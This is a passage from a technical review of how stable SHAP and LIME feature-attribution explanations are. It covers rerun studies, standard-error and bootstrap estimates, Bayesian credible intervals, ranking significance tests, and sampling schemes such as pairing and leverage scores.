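| Dataset | SHAP had higher $k$ | Equal | LIME had higher $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Diabetes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
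| Heart disease | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| Mobile-phone prices | 84% | 12% | 4% |

SHAP's scores on the churn and diabetes data were nearly identical between runs, which implies that the background rows did not change, so the comparison is little help in estimating the error from choosing those rows. DiCE often did no better than random scores. The separation between neighbouring features in the ranking changed little with fewer runs, except on the mobile-phone data, where it looked too large with five runs.

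Conti and colleagues point out that a method returning the same arbitrary scores every time would get the highest possible $k$. They also show that two features with equal average scores can appear well separated if one varies much more than the other. If both means are 0.10 and the standard deviations are 0.001 and 0.02, the distance is about 0.94, which is enough to pass, even though each feature ranks higher in half the runs.

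### Repeated SHAP runs on four datasets

Hwang and colleagues, who gave the example of Alice's loan application, ran the most detailed rerun study of SHAP. They trained decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and two kinds of neural network (a simple one and an FT-Transformer) on four datasets. They explained every case in a held-out test set five times, each time with 100 new background rows, a number they chose because it is common in SHAP tutorials. They then compared all ten pairs of runs.

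The table shows how often two KernelSHAP runs disagreed for the FT-Transformer, with background rows drawn at random. The study does not give the leading-feature figure for the income data.

| Dataset | Features | Test cases | Coalitions evaluated | Different top-three set | Different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 16 | 198 | 1,024 of 65,536 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | All 256 | 30% | 5.9% |
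| Virginia income survey | 8 | 9,192 | All 256 | 24% | – |
| Consumer credit | 10 | 9,000 | All 1,024 | 49% | 42.9% |

On the German credit and diabetes data, most changes affected second or third place in the ranking. On the consumer-credit data, the top-ranked feature varied across the five runs for 67.7% of people.

Euclidean distance flagged almost none of these comparisons. Hwang and colleagues counted a distance as large if it exceeded the typical distance between two randomly generated explanations. Each random explanation divides a total score of 0.4 among the features, with most of it going to the top third. For ten features, the lowest threshold over the range of settings they considered is about 0.125. On the consumer-credit data, explanations with random background rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 from those with the full training set as background.

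For the top-three sets, the reference came from a model that slightly shuffles a shared ranking. Its threshold on the German credit data was a Jaccard distance of 0.298. Two different top-three sets are always at least 0.5 apart, so any change of membership counted as large. The two tests are therefore not equally strict, which explains some of the contrast between them. But the percentages in the table are the share of lists that changed, and do not depend on either reference.

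The study also includes a five-run report for Alice:

| Feature | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
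| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

No two of Alice's five runs had the same top three features, and no feature was in the top three more than three times. The feature "existing credits" ranked second in one run and eleventh in another. Alice is an extreme case. For the median applicant in the German credit data, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

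Disagreement was much more common on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, where each KernelSHAP explanation kept only ten of them. Two runs had different top-three sets in 78% to 84% of comparisons. In most of these cases, a feature in one run's top three had a score of zero in the other run, because feature selection had dropped it.

### Rerunning the explainer and retraining the model

Hwang and colleagues also retrained each model with new seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. On the two small datasets, German credit and diabetes, retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning the explainer did, though not for every model. On the two large datasets, rerunning the explainer changed them more. Dataset size could plausibly explain the difference, because a model trained on a few hundred rows depends more on chance, but four datasets are too few to establish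 this.

This comparison shows where to spend effort, since more background rows will not help much if the explanations differ mainly because the models do. Retraining can change the ranking even when the explainer has no sampling error. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are correlated and play symmetric roles, no ranking can at once reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found that rankings of overall feature importance, as opposed to explanations of single predictions, were unstable under retraining in 68% of them. Rerunning SHAP on one saved model would not reveal this instability.

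Hwang and colleagues do not attribute all the variation between explainer runs to the background rows, because their seeds did not control all the explainer's random choices.

Using the full training set as background helps separate the effect of the background rows from that of the sampled coalitions. On the diabetes data, where KernelSHAP evaluated every coalition, the share of flagged comparisons then fell to about zero. On the German credit data, the top-three set for two neural networks still differed between runs in about 9% to 13% of comparisons. The background was the same in every run, so these differences must have come mainly from the sampled coalitions.

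### Checks that miss instability

Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP both force SHAP values to have the right total, however few samples they use, so checking the total, as many users do, doesn't detect instability. Every column in the table of five runs has the right total of 0.42, although the feature in third place and the sign of one score vary between runs.

The additivity check is still useful for finding other errors. Hwang and colleagues used it to compare explanations from separate batches of runs. For some neural networks, the reconstructed outputs differed between batches by up to 0.216, so comparing those batches could not isolate the effect of the background. Within each set of five reruns, the reconstructed outputs matched to numerical precision, even on the consumer-credit data, where the leading feature often changed.

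The usual check for LIME is $R^2$, which the LIME library returns with each explanation, but it can be high by chance when a surrogate has many coefficients and few perturbations to fit. Without a penalty, a surrogate with ten features and an intercept can fit 11 perturbations perfectly, whatever the model outputs. With 21 equally weighted perturbations and outputs that are pure noise, the average $R^2$ is still 0.5, even though a new sample would give completely different coefficients.

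Testing the surrogate on fresh perturbations removes this problem but can still miss changes in the coefficients. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, explained 250 predictions of random forests trained on census data, using several methods of drawing the perturbations. The choice of method changed the coefficients without comparably changing how well the surrogates predicted the forests' outputs on held-out data. This can happen when features are correlated. If two features almost always have the same value, a surrogate that gives all the weight to one feature predicts nearly as well as one that gives it all to the other.

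A surrogate can also agree well with the model on average but fit poorly near the explained input. In another of Burger's experiments, surrogates had an average skill of 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the input, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than a constant prediction.

A surrogate's fit does not reliably indicate its stability. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) summarises a model's behaviour across a dataset with a linear surrogate, and tests stability by refitting the surrogate to 50 random resamples of the data. Among the datasets tested, bike sharing had the worst linear fit but fairly stable coefficients, while California housing had a moderate fit and the least stable coefficients. Patel likewise found that changing how the data represented age altered the attributions but left LIME's $R^2$ almost constant.

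A confident prediction, such as the 94% probability that Alice is a bad credit risk, can still have an unstable explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of confident predictions (probabilities of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with explanations of uncertain ones (0.4 to 0.6). Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more, but on the consumer-credit data, the rankings for confident predictions varied as much or more for several types of model.

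Small attributions may explain this result. Only 6.7% of people in the consumer-credit data fell seriously behind on their payments, so a predicted risk of 3%, which counts as confident, is only about 0.04 below the average. If ten features share that difference and no large effects cancel out, most of their scores will be a few thousandths apart, and very small sampling errors can change their order. Hwang and colleagues suggest that small gaps between scores may be a reason, but they did not test whether the rarity of missed payments causes those gaps.

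## Estimating the uncertainty of an explanation

Rerunning an explanation measures its variation directly, but 20 runs take 20 times as much computation as one. A single run often contains enough information to estimate its standard error, because it combines many random draws whose spread indicates how much a different sample would have changed the result.

### Standard errors for permutation sampling

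For permutation sampling, the standard error of a feature's estimated SHAP value is the standard deviation of its marginal contributions divided by $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of feature orders sampled. If 400 contributions average 0.12 and have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error is 0.015, and an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.15.

The formula requires independent draws, so it needs an adjustment when a program runs through each order forwards and then backwards. In the three-feature game, feature 1 contributes 0 in one direction and 1 in the other, so every pair averages 0.5. The true standard error is zero, but a program that treated 50 pairs as 100 independent contributions would report 0.05. The program should average each pair first and use the standard deviation of those averages.

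Small samples can also hide variation. With five independent orders, feature 1 makes the same contribution in all five about 6% of the time. The estimated standard error is then zero, although the score is wrong by 0.5. Rare interactions cause the same problem in larger samples. If a feature matters only when a particular combination of features precedes it, and this happens in 1% of orders, a sample of 100 orders has a 37% chance of including no such order.

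If every order uses the same random sample of background rows, the analyst has to add the error from those rows separately. For example, independent standard errors of 0.015 from the orders and 0.020 from the rows combine to 0.025. If the program draws a new random row for each order, the spread of the contributions already includes both sources of error.

### Scaling up from smaller batches

KernelSHAP has no separate contributions to average, because one regression produces all the scores. Covert and Lee therefore estimate its error from smaller regressions. While the program collects $n$ coalitions for the main fit, it also fits a separate regression to each batch of $m$ coalitions. The spread of the batch results gives the covariance matrix for a sample of size $m$. Since the variance falls roughly as $1/n$, the matrix for the full sample is

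$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi_n)\approx\frac{m}{n}\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\phi_m)$$

Suppose a program divides 2,000 coalitions into 20 batches of 100, and a feature's score has a standard deviation of 0.10 across the batches. The score's standard error in the full fit is about $0.10\sqrt{100/2{,}000}$, or 0.022. The method needs no extra model runs. The covariance matrix also shows how the errors of different features are correlated, which matters when comparing two scores.

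Covert and Lee's unbiased version of KernelSHAP can estimate standard errors without batches because its scores depend linearly on an average over the sampled coalitions. The program can estimate the covariance of that average as it runs and convert it into standard errors with a fixed matrix.

When Goldwasser and Hooker tried the batch method in their 2023 paper, some of the estimated variances were badly wrong. They divided 1,000 coalitions into 20 groups of 50, on datasets that mostly had about 20 features. Even with normally distributed scores, a standard deviation estimated from 20 groups can easily be 30% too high or too low. Small groups add to the problem, because 50 coalitions are barely enough to determine 20 scores. By the rough correction for small regressions given earlier, the batch method would overstate the standard error by about 30% in this case. More groups give a steadier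 estimate of the spread, but each group contains fewer coalitions and may have no unique fit.

### Deciding when to stop

Covert and Lee use these standard errors to decide when a program has sampled enough. It stops when the largest standard error is less than a chosen fraction $t$ of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions:

$$\max_i \operatorname{SE}(\hat\phi_i)<t\left(\max_i\hat\phi_i-\min_i\hat\phi_i\right)$$

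The same rule gives a forecast of the total number of samples. Let $\sigma$ be the largest per-sample standard deviation, which is a score's standard error multiplied by $\sqrt n$, and let $R$ be the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. The required number is

$$\hat N=\frac{1}{t^2}\left(\frac{\sigma}{R}\right)^2$$

Suppose estimates from batches of 100 coalitions have a standard deviation of 0.2, so that $\sigma=0.2\times\sqrt{100}=2$, and the attributions span a range of $R=0.5$. Then $(\sigma/R)^2=16$. A 5% threshold requires $16\times400=6{,}400$ samples and gives a largest standard error of 0.025, while a 1% threshold requires $16\times10{,}000=160{,}000$ samples and gives 0.005. After a few hundred samples, a user can therefore see whether the desired precision would take too much computation.

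Covert and Lee compared the forecast number of samples with the number actually required, using a 0.5% threshold for SHAP values on the census-income data. The forecasts were too high on average but became more accurate as the run went on. One likely reason for the early bias is that the formula uses the largest of several noisy standard deviations, which tends to be an overestimate.

Meeting the threshold does not guarantee a stable ranking. With a range of 0.5 and a 1% threshold, two features whose true scores differ by 0.004 would still appear in the wrong order in about 29% of runs, if each has a standard error of 0.005 and their errors are independent. The rule can also require far too many samples when all the attributions are nearly equal, because the range is then close to zero, so a program also needs an upper limit on the number of samples.

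### Bootstrap estimates and their failures

The bootstrap estimates the standard error without using small batches. The program draws $n$ coalitions with replacement from the $n$ it has already evaluated, refits the regression, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of the refitted scores is the estimate. Each refit reuses stored values of $v(S)$, so the only extra computation is solving the regressions. Goldwasser and Hooker used 200 resamples per explanation.

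Goldwasser and Hooker also tested a least-squares formula that needs less computation. It keeps the coalitions fixed and calculates how noise in each $v(S)$ from sampling background rows affects the scores, so it omits the error from the choice of coalitions. They argue that this error is small because KernelSHAP has little bias, but even an unbiased estimator can vary widely between samples. In the three-feature game, every background row gives the same output for a given coalition, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, while the actual standard error with 100 draws is about 0.065 for features 1 and 2. In the experiments, the formula agreed closely with the bootstrap, probably because each coalition used only 10 background points, which made the noise in $v(S)$ large.

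The ordinary bootstrap overstates uncertainty when a program samples distinct coalitions and covers a large share of them. Once the program has evaluated every coalition, the scores are exact, but bootstrap resamples still differ. For a simple average of $n$ values drawn without replacement from $N$, the correct standard error is the usual one multiplied by $\sqrt{1-n/N}$. This factor is 0.71 when the sample includes half the values and zero when it includes all of them.

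Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, published in January, proposes a bootstrap with this correction built in. The accompanying version of KernelSHAP fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance, draws distinct coalitions within each size and adds the complement of each. The Symmetric bootstrap then omits some of the sampled coalitions, counts an equal number twice and counts the rest once. The number counted twice is

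$$n_2=\frac n2\left(1-\frac nN\right)$$

If the program sampled 20 of 40 coalitions of some size, each resample omits 5, doubles 5 and keeps 10 as they are. If it sampled all 40, every resample is identical to the original and the estimated error is correctly zero. Aanes compares this with the doubled half bootstrap, a 2014 method by Antal and Tillé that keeps each coalition once with probability $n/N$, then picks half of the remaining coalitions at random and counts those twice.

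Aanes tested both methods and the bootstrap built into the R package *shapr* on life-expectancy data, checking their uncertainty estimates against the spread of the scores across 300 complete runs.

| Method | 5 features, 16 of 32 coalitions | 16 features, 402 of 65,536 coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric bootstrap | Much better than Doubled half, sometimes slightly too small | Close |
| Doubled half bootstrap | Poor | Close |
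| *shapr*'s bootstrap | Sometimes slightly too large | Too small for most features |

In the smaller study, on average, 50 of the 300 Doubled half resamples and 16 of the 300 Symmetric ones had no unique fit. Aanes discarded them, which may have distorted the estimates. The underestimates from *shapr* in the larger study are more worrying in practice, because sampling is most useful with many features, and a standard error that is too small makes an unstable explanation look reliable. Aanes does not identify the cause of these underestimates. Both studies test the methods on linear models and a single dataset, so they don't show how the methods perform on models with strong interactions.

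### Credible intervals from BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, obtain the uncertainty from a Bayesian regression instead. Their method has a version for LIME, called BayesLIME, and one for KernelSHAP, called BayesSHAP. Both assume that the black-box model's output $y_j$ for perturbation $j$ is a linear function plus random noise:

$$y_j=\phi^\top z_j+\varepsilon_j,\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{w_j}\right),\qquad \phi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

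Here $z_j$ describes the perturbation, $w_j$ is its weight and $\phi$ holds the attributions. The noise represents the mismatch between the surrogate and the black-box model, which can be larger for perturbations with less weight. The noise level $\sigma^2$ also has a prior, but Slack and colleagues make it so weak that the data almost entirely determine the result.

The best estimate of $\phi$ under these assumptions is

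$$\hat\phi=(Z^\top WZ+I)^{-1}Z^\top Wy$$

where $Z$ contains the perturbations, $W$ their weights and $y$ the outputs. This is a ridge regression with a penalty of 1. Given the same perturbations and weights, BayesLIME therefore returns the same attributions as LIME with that penalty, and adds intervals around them. To compute the intervals, the program draws many possible values of $\sigma^2$ and $\phi$ from their joint distribution given the data. The central 95% of the draws for a feature form its credible interval. If the assumptions hold, the coefficient lies in that interval with 95% probability.

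In an example from COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, the intervals from 100 perturbations overlapped so much that it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 perturbations, the intervals were narrow enough to identify the defendant's sex as the most important. LIME's scores for the two sample sizes contradicted each other, and without intervals a user would not have known that the scores from 100 perturbations were unreliable.

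Slack and colleagues also derive a rule for how many more perturbations an explanation needs. The program first fits a small number of seed perturbations, $S$. The additional number is

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar w\,(W_{\max}/z)^2}-S$$

where $s^2$ is the weighted mean squared error of the seed fit, $\bar w$ is the average weight, $W_{\max}$ is the desired precision and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The 4 appears because the rule assumes that each feature is present in half the perturbations. A variable that is 0 or 1 with equal chance has a variance of 1/4, and the variance of its coefficient is inversely proportional to that.

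Suppose 200 seed perturbations have an average weight of 0.25 and a mean squared error of 0.05, and the user wants a precision of 0.05. The formula gives a total of about 1,230 perturbations, which is 1,030 more than the seed set. In the formula, $W_{\max}$ is the distance from the centre of the interval to either end, although the paper describes it as the interval's width. A total width of 0.05 would take about four times as many perturbations.

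For images of the handwritten digit 4, starting from 200 seed perturbations, the estimated number of perturbations needed ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter ones. Using those numbers produced intervals that closely matched the requested precision. Because the number needed varies so much between images, it makes sense to set it separately for each input.

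To check the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed 95% intervals from 100 perturbations and counted how often they contained the values obtained from 10,000.

| Data | BayesLIME | BayesSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 87.9% |
| German credit | 96.9% | 89.6% |
| ImageNet photographs, four classes | 91.4–94.8% | 89.2–94.6% |
| Handwritten digits, 1 to 7 | 95.2–97.2% | 90.1–98.4% |

BayesLIME's coverage was close to 95% throughout. BayesSHAP's intervals were often too narrow. On COMPAS, they missed the reference value 12% of the time, more than twice the intended rate. The intervals also do not account for feature selection. If a program first chooses the top features and then computes intervals only for those, the intervals leave out the chance that another sample would have selected different features.

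### A precise estimate of a poor surrogate

The reference values in this test were surrogate coefficients computed from a larger sample. Good coverage therefore means that the intervals reflect sampling error, but the surrogate may still describe the model badly.

Suppose a model outputs 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. LIME switches each feature on with probability one half and gives all perturbations equal weight. With many perturbations, the best linear surrogate is

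$$-0.25+0.5z_1+0.5z_2$$

With 10,000 perturbations, each coefficient has a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 0.51. But removing either feature from an input that has both lowers the model's output by 1, not 0.5. The surrogate also predicts 0.75 for that input, while the model outputs 1. More perturbations would narrow the intervals without reducing either error.

Slack and colleagues measure this mismatch separately through the noise term $\varepsilon$. They calculate its distribution given the data and use the probability density at zero, which is higher when the surrogate fits better, as an indicator of quality. As the number of perturbations grows, the uncertainty in the coefficients shrinks to zero, while the error term converges to the mismatch of the best linear fit. They acknowledge that their method, like LIME and SHAP, is limited when the model is highly nonlinear near the input being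 explained.

For SHAP, a large error term indicates interactions between features. It does not mean that the scores are wrong, since even the exact Shapley values leave such an error in the three-feature game.

### Why separate intervals do not settle a ranking

Two features can have a clear order even when their intervals overlap. Suppose their scores are 0.20 and 0.14, each with a standard error of 0.02. The 95% intervals, 0.16 to 0.24 and 0.10 to 0.18, overlap. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.028 and an interval of roughly 0.005 to 0.115, which excludes zero. If the errors have a correlation of −0.8, as they do for features 1 and 2 when KernelSHAP estimates the three-feature game, the standard error of the difference rises to 0.038 and its interval includes zero. The individual intervals are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough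 to tell whether the order is reliable.

Choosing which features to compare after seeing their scores also makes ordinary significance tests unreliable. If 20 features have equal true scores and independent errors, the highest estimate is on average about 1.9 standard errors too high. A test comparing this feature with a lower-ranked one is therefore likely to find a difference that does not exist.

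*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) uses tests that account for this selection. To verify the top feature, the program compares it with every other feature. For each rival, it calculates how likely such a large lead would be if the rival were truly at least as important, given that the top feature came first in this sample. The top feature passes only if all these probabilities are at most a chosen level $\alpha$. When the runner-up is the strongest rival, passing at the 5% level requires a lead of at least 1.96 standard errors of the difference. The scores of 0.20 and 0.14 would pass if their errors were independent, because the gap is 2.1 standard errors. Because the top feature has to beat every rival, adding features does not make a false result more likely, and the test needs no further correction.

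Goldwasser and Hooker apply this comparison in two procedures. The ranking procedure tests the top feature against every feature below it, then the second against every feature below that, and so on until a test fails. The set procedure checks whether the top $k$ features, in any order, belong in the top $k$, where the user fixes $k$ in advance. Each feature in the set must pass the test against every feature outside it.

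The applicant in the earlier example, whose prediction was explained five times, had average scores of 0.200 for income, 0.120 for debt, 0.054 for age and 0.050 for savings. If each average has an independent standard error of 0.01, income and debt pass easily. Age fails because its lead over savings is only 0.3 times the standard error of their difference. The program can report the first two ranks but not the third, nor can it report the top-three set, which also depends on age ranking above savings.

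The experiments covered neural networks on five datasets, with 30 inputs per dataset and 50 runs per input. For the ranking and set procedures, the highest error rate for any input was 4% at the 5% level, 8% at the 10% level and 12% at the 20% level. Runs that verified nothing counted as correct, so these rates do not show how often the tests gave a useful answer. On the German credit data, the program could not verify even the top feature for over 25% of inputs at the 5% level. It verified one rank for a typical input and six in the best case.

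The tests assume that the errors in different features' scores are independent, but KernelSHAP estimates all the scores from the same coalitions, so their errors can be correlated. Goldwasser and Hooker found the tests somewhat conservative in practice, but a strong negative correlation can make them too lenient. In the three-feature game, features 1 and 2 are tied, so any verified leader is an error. If the errors in their scores had a correlation of −0.8, the 5% test would identify a leader in about 14% of runs with many draws.

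### Sampling until the ranking is clear

A program could keep sampling until the top features pass a significance test, but repeated testing makes a false positive more likely. Running an ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches raises the overall error rate to about 14%. Goldwasser and Hooker propose two algorithms that address this problem in different ways.

SPRT-SHAP uses KernelSHAP with a sequential probability ratio test, a method that remains valid however often the program checks the results. It compares how well the data fits the observed order with how well it fits the opposite order, and requires strong evidence before stopping. StableSHAP uses permutation sampling with separate orders for each feature. When it cannot separate two features, it discards their samples and draws new ones. The new number for each feature is

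$$n'=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}\right)^2(s_i^2+s_j^2)$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the standard deviations of the two features' marginal contributions. A gap of 0.02 and standard deviations of 0.2 give about 770 orders per feature at the 5% level. Even if the estimated gap is correct, a new sample of that size will pass only about half the time. Adding 10%, the example buffer in the paper, raises the chance to about 54%.

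Discarding old samples makes each test independent of the previous one, but each additional test is still another chance for error. For two tied features, two independent tests at the 10% level have a 19% chance of wrongly ranking one feature above the other at least once. In the experiments, StableSHAP's highest error rates reached but did not exceed the 10% and 20% limits. SPRT-SHAP made fewer errors, but at the 10% level it did not verify a ranking of the top five features on any of the five datasets within its sample limit.

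For LIME, Goldwasser and Hooker adapted S-LIME by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of selected features. The error rate never exceeded 8%, even when 20% was permitted, but the procedure could not verify an ordered top five on two of the five datasets.

### Which packages report standard errors

Users of R can get standard errors directly from the package *kernelshap*, while the Python library *shap* does not document an equivalent.

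| Function | Standard errors | Automatic stopping |
|---|---|---|
| R: *kernelshap()* | Yes | Yes, at 0.5% of the attribution range |
| R: *permshap()* | Yes | Yes, at 1% of the attribution range |
| Python: KernelExplainer | None documented | No |
| Python: PermutationExplainer | None documented | No |

Both R functions use Covert and Lee's stopping rule. According to the *kernelshap* documentation, the output includes the standard errors, the number of iterations and a *converged* flag for each explained row. The flag is needed because the function returns a result even if it reaches its limit of 100 iterations without meeting the threshold. When the functions compute exact values, there is no coalition-sampling error.

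According to the *permshap* documentation, Python's permutation method is similar but lacks standard errors and early stopping. The ModelOriented change log describes Python's KernelSHAP as using a similar mix of enumeration and sampling, but without repeating it until the scores converge. SHAP's own documentation lists an *error_bounds* option for PermutationExplainer, off by default, but does not explain it. For both PermutationExplainer and KernelExplainer, the documentation describes only SHAP values as output. The SHAP release notes list no standard-error feature in recent versions, through version 0.52.0 (May 2026).

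Python users can instead run the explainer several times with independent random draws and average the scores. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. For example, five runs with a standard deviation of 0.016 give a standard error of about 0.007. If each run draws new background rows, the standard error includes the error from choosing them. The R functions leave out this error because they treat the background data as fixed, even when they have picked 200 rows at random.

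## Reducing the variation for a given number of model queries

Running the model more often reduces the standard error, but an analyst can often get a more accurate explanation from the same number of queries by choosing the coalitions differently or making better use of their values. Some models can be explained without sampling coalitions.

### Exact values where they are affordable

With up to 11 features, the SHAP library's default budget covers every coalition, so there is no coalition-sampling error to reduce. With more features, an exact calculation must use the model's structure. Olsen and Jullum list explicit formulas for linear models, as well as TreeSHAP, an algorithm for models built from decision trees. A later version, Linear TreeSHAP, cuts the computing time from polynomial to linear.

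TreeSHAP has no sampling error, but its path-dependent version computes a different quantity from KernelSHAP. When a feature is absent, this version follows both branches of any split on that feature and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. Mayer and Wüthrich warn that TreeSHAP therefore usually gives different results from the sampling methods, which fill in absent features from background rows.

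Suppose 50 of 100 people in the training data have a good payment history, and 40 of those 50 also have sufficient savings. Of the other 50 people, 10 have sufficient savings. A tree approves only applicants with both, and the applicant has both. These are the exact Shapley values:

| Calculation | Payment history | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features filled from the 100 rows | 0.30 | 0.30 |
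| Path-dependent, tree splits on payment history first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree splits on savings first | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The two trees give the same decision for every applicant, but the path-dependent scores depend on the order of the splits. An analyst who switches from KernelSHAP to TreeSHAP to remove noise should use the version with background rows, or accept that the scores will measure a different quantity.

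### Evaluating each coalition with its complement

Paired sampling evaluates every sampled coalition $S$ together with its complement, $D\setminus S$. To see why this helps, we can split the value function into two parts:

$$v(S)=\underbrace{\frac{v(S)+v(D\setminus S)}{2}}_{\text{even part}}+\underbrace{\frac{v(S)-v(D\setminus S)}{2}}_{\text{odd part}}$$

The even part is the same for a coalition and its complement, while the odd part changes sign. A feature's marginal contribution to the even part in one order cancels its contribution in the reverse order, so the even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value. It only adds noise to the estimate, and pairing removes that noise.

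In the three-feature game, where the model approves only if features 1 and 2 are both present, the odd part is $-0.5$ plus 0.5 for each of those two features that is present. A linear regression can fit this exactly because it is a constant plus a separate term for each feature. Two pairs, {1} with {2, 3} and {2} with {1, 3}, are enough to give the exact values (0.5, 0.5, 0). Without pairing, 100 random coalitions still leave a standard error of about 0.065 in the first two scores.

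Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) proved that this works for every game without interactions among three or more features. Paired KernelSHAP is then exact with any $d-1$ linearly independent coalitions and their complements, and permutation sampling is exact with one order and its reverse. With 20 features, each method needs only 40 of the more than one million possible evaluations of $v$, including those for the empty and full coalitions.

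Real models usually have some higher-order interactions, so pairing reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Covert and Lee measured the gain by explaining 100 predictions from each of four datasets, with 100 runs per prediction. They counted the samples each estimator needed to bring its mean squared error below a fixed value. The table shows these sample counts relative to paired KernelSHAP.

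| Dataset | KernelSHAP, unpaired | Unbiased version, paired | Unbiased version, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 12.7 | 129 | 381 |
| Bank marketing | 7.4 | 91 | 176 |
| German credit | 13.7 | 422 | 17,437 |
| Breast-cancer subtypes | 2.5 | 40 | 90 |

KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 13.7 times as many samples without pairing as with it. For the same number of samples, pairing would cut the standard error to 27% to 63% of its unpaired size. The unbiased version also benefited from pairing but remained far less efficient than KernelSHAP.

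### When pairing does not help

Mayer and Wüthrich also proved that pairing never increases KernelSHAP's variance in large samples. However, their result compares $n$ pairs with $n$ single coalitions, so the paired version uses twice as many model queries. For an equal number of queries, their formulas give a simple condition. Take the residual, which is the part of $v$ that the exact Shapley values fail to reproduce, and let $o$ and $e$ be the average squares of its odd and even parts. If the two parts are spread similarly over the coalitions, then

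$$\frac{\text{variance with pairing}}{\text{variance without pairing}}\approx\frac{2o}{o+e}$$

Pairing therefore reduces the variance when the even part is larger than the odd part. If a model with three features outputs 1 only when all three are present, the odd part makes up a tenth of the squared residual, and pairing cuts the variance by 80%. If the model outputs 1 when an odd number of the three features is present, the residual is entirely odd. The second member of each pair then adds no information, and pairing doubles the variance. Few real models are likely to behave like this, and the even part must have dominated in all four of Covert and Lee's datasets.

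The unbiased version of KernelSHAP is more vulnerable to harm from pairing. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, derived the exact condition under which pairing helps this version and found cases in which it made the estimates worse. Pairing always helps if the model's output never changes sign, as with probabilities, but it can do harm if the output can take both signs, as with log-odds. Covert and Lee had concluded that pairing lowers the variance of each score for any game, but their proof covers each entry of the vector $\hat b$ separately, and a score combines several entries whose errors can be correlated.

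In an example with ten features, Mayer and Wüthrich found that paired KernelSHAP did better than paired permutation sampling for the same number of evaluations of $v$. A paired order gave a smaller error than a pair of coalitions, but it took about 20 evaluations instead of two.

Permutation sampling has an advantage over KernelSHAP when some features do not interact with the rest. In another example, two of five features interacted only with each other. Permutation sampling gave the exact scores for both from one feature order and its reverse, while KernelSHAP with 100 random pairs estimated the first feature's score as −0.86 instead of −0.82.

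The SHAP library's KernelExplainer already pairs the coalitions it samples, so its users get most of the benefit of pairing. However, Olsen and Jullum found that when the number of features is even, version 0.46.0 does not pair coalitions that contain exactly half of them. With ten features and a budget of 100, this affects about 12% of the random draws. Olsen and Jullum could not tell whether this was deliberate, and they propose pairing those coalitions too.

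### Which coalition sizes to sample

Another choice is how often to draw coalitions of each size. Ordinary KernelSHAP draws very small and very large coalitions most often. In 2025, Musco and Witter proposed drawing coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores instead. A coalition's leverage score measures how much its value affects its fitted value in the full regression. For KernelSHAP, the score is $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$, so the scores for each size add up to the same total, and the program picks each size with equal probability.

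With 20 features, ordinary sampling draws coalitions of one feature about 15% of the time and coalitions of ten about 3% of the time. Leverage-score sampling draws each about 5% of the time. The regression then corrects for the changed probabilities by giving a coalition of ten about a fifth as much weight as a coalition of one.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, restate the guarantee for this method. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted scores have a weighted squared error over all coalitions of at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the smallest possible, if the number of sampled coalitions is of the order

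$$d\log\frac d\delta+\frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

This is a statement about the fit, but it also limits the error in the scores. The excess squared error of the fit equals $(d-1)/d$ times the summed squared errors of the scores, so

$$\sum_{i\in D}(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\le\varepsilon\,\frac{d}{d-1}\,\text{error}(\phi)$$

where $\text{error}(\phi)$ is the weighted squared error that the exact Shapley values leave. In the three-feature game, $\text{error}(\phi)$ is 1/3, so $\varepsilon=0.1$ limits the sum of the three squared errors to 0.05. For an additive model the limit is zero. The guarantee leaves out a constant factor, so an analyst cannot use it to calculate a budget.

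In experiments, the benefit of leverage scores is harder to separate from that of other improvements. Fumagalli and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which KernelSHAP with leverage-score sampling, ordinary KernelSHAP and permutation sampling were all among the most accurate estimators. They also report that pairing improves the leverage-score version. Their own experiments used leverage scores in every version of KernelSHAP's regression, so the results do not show how much the scores contributed.

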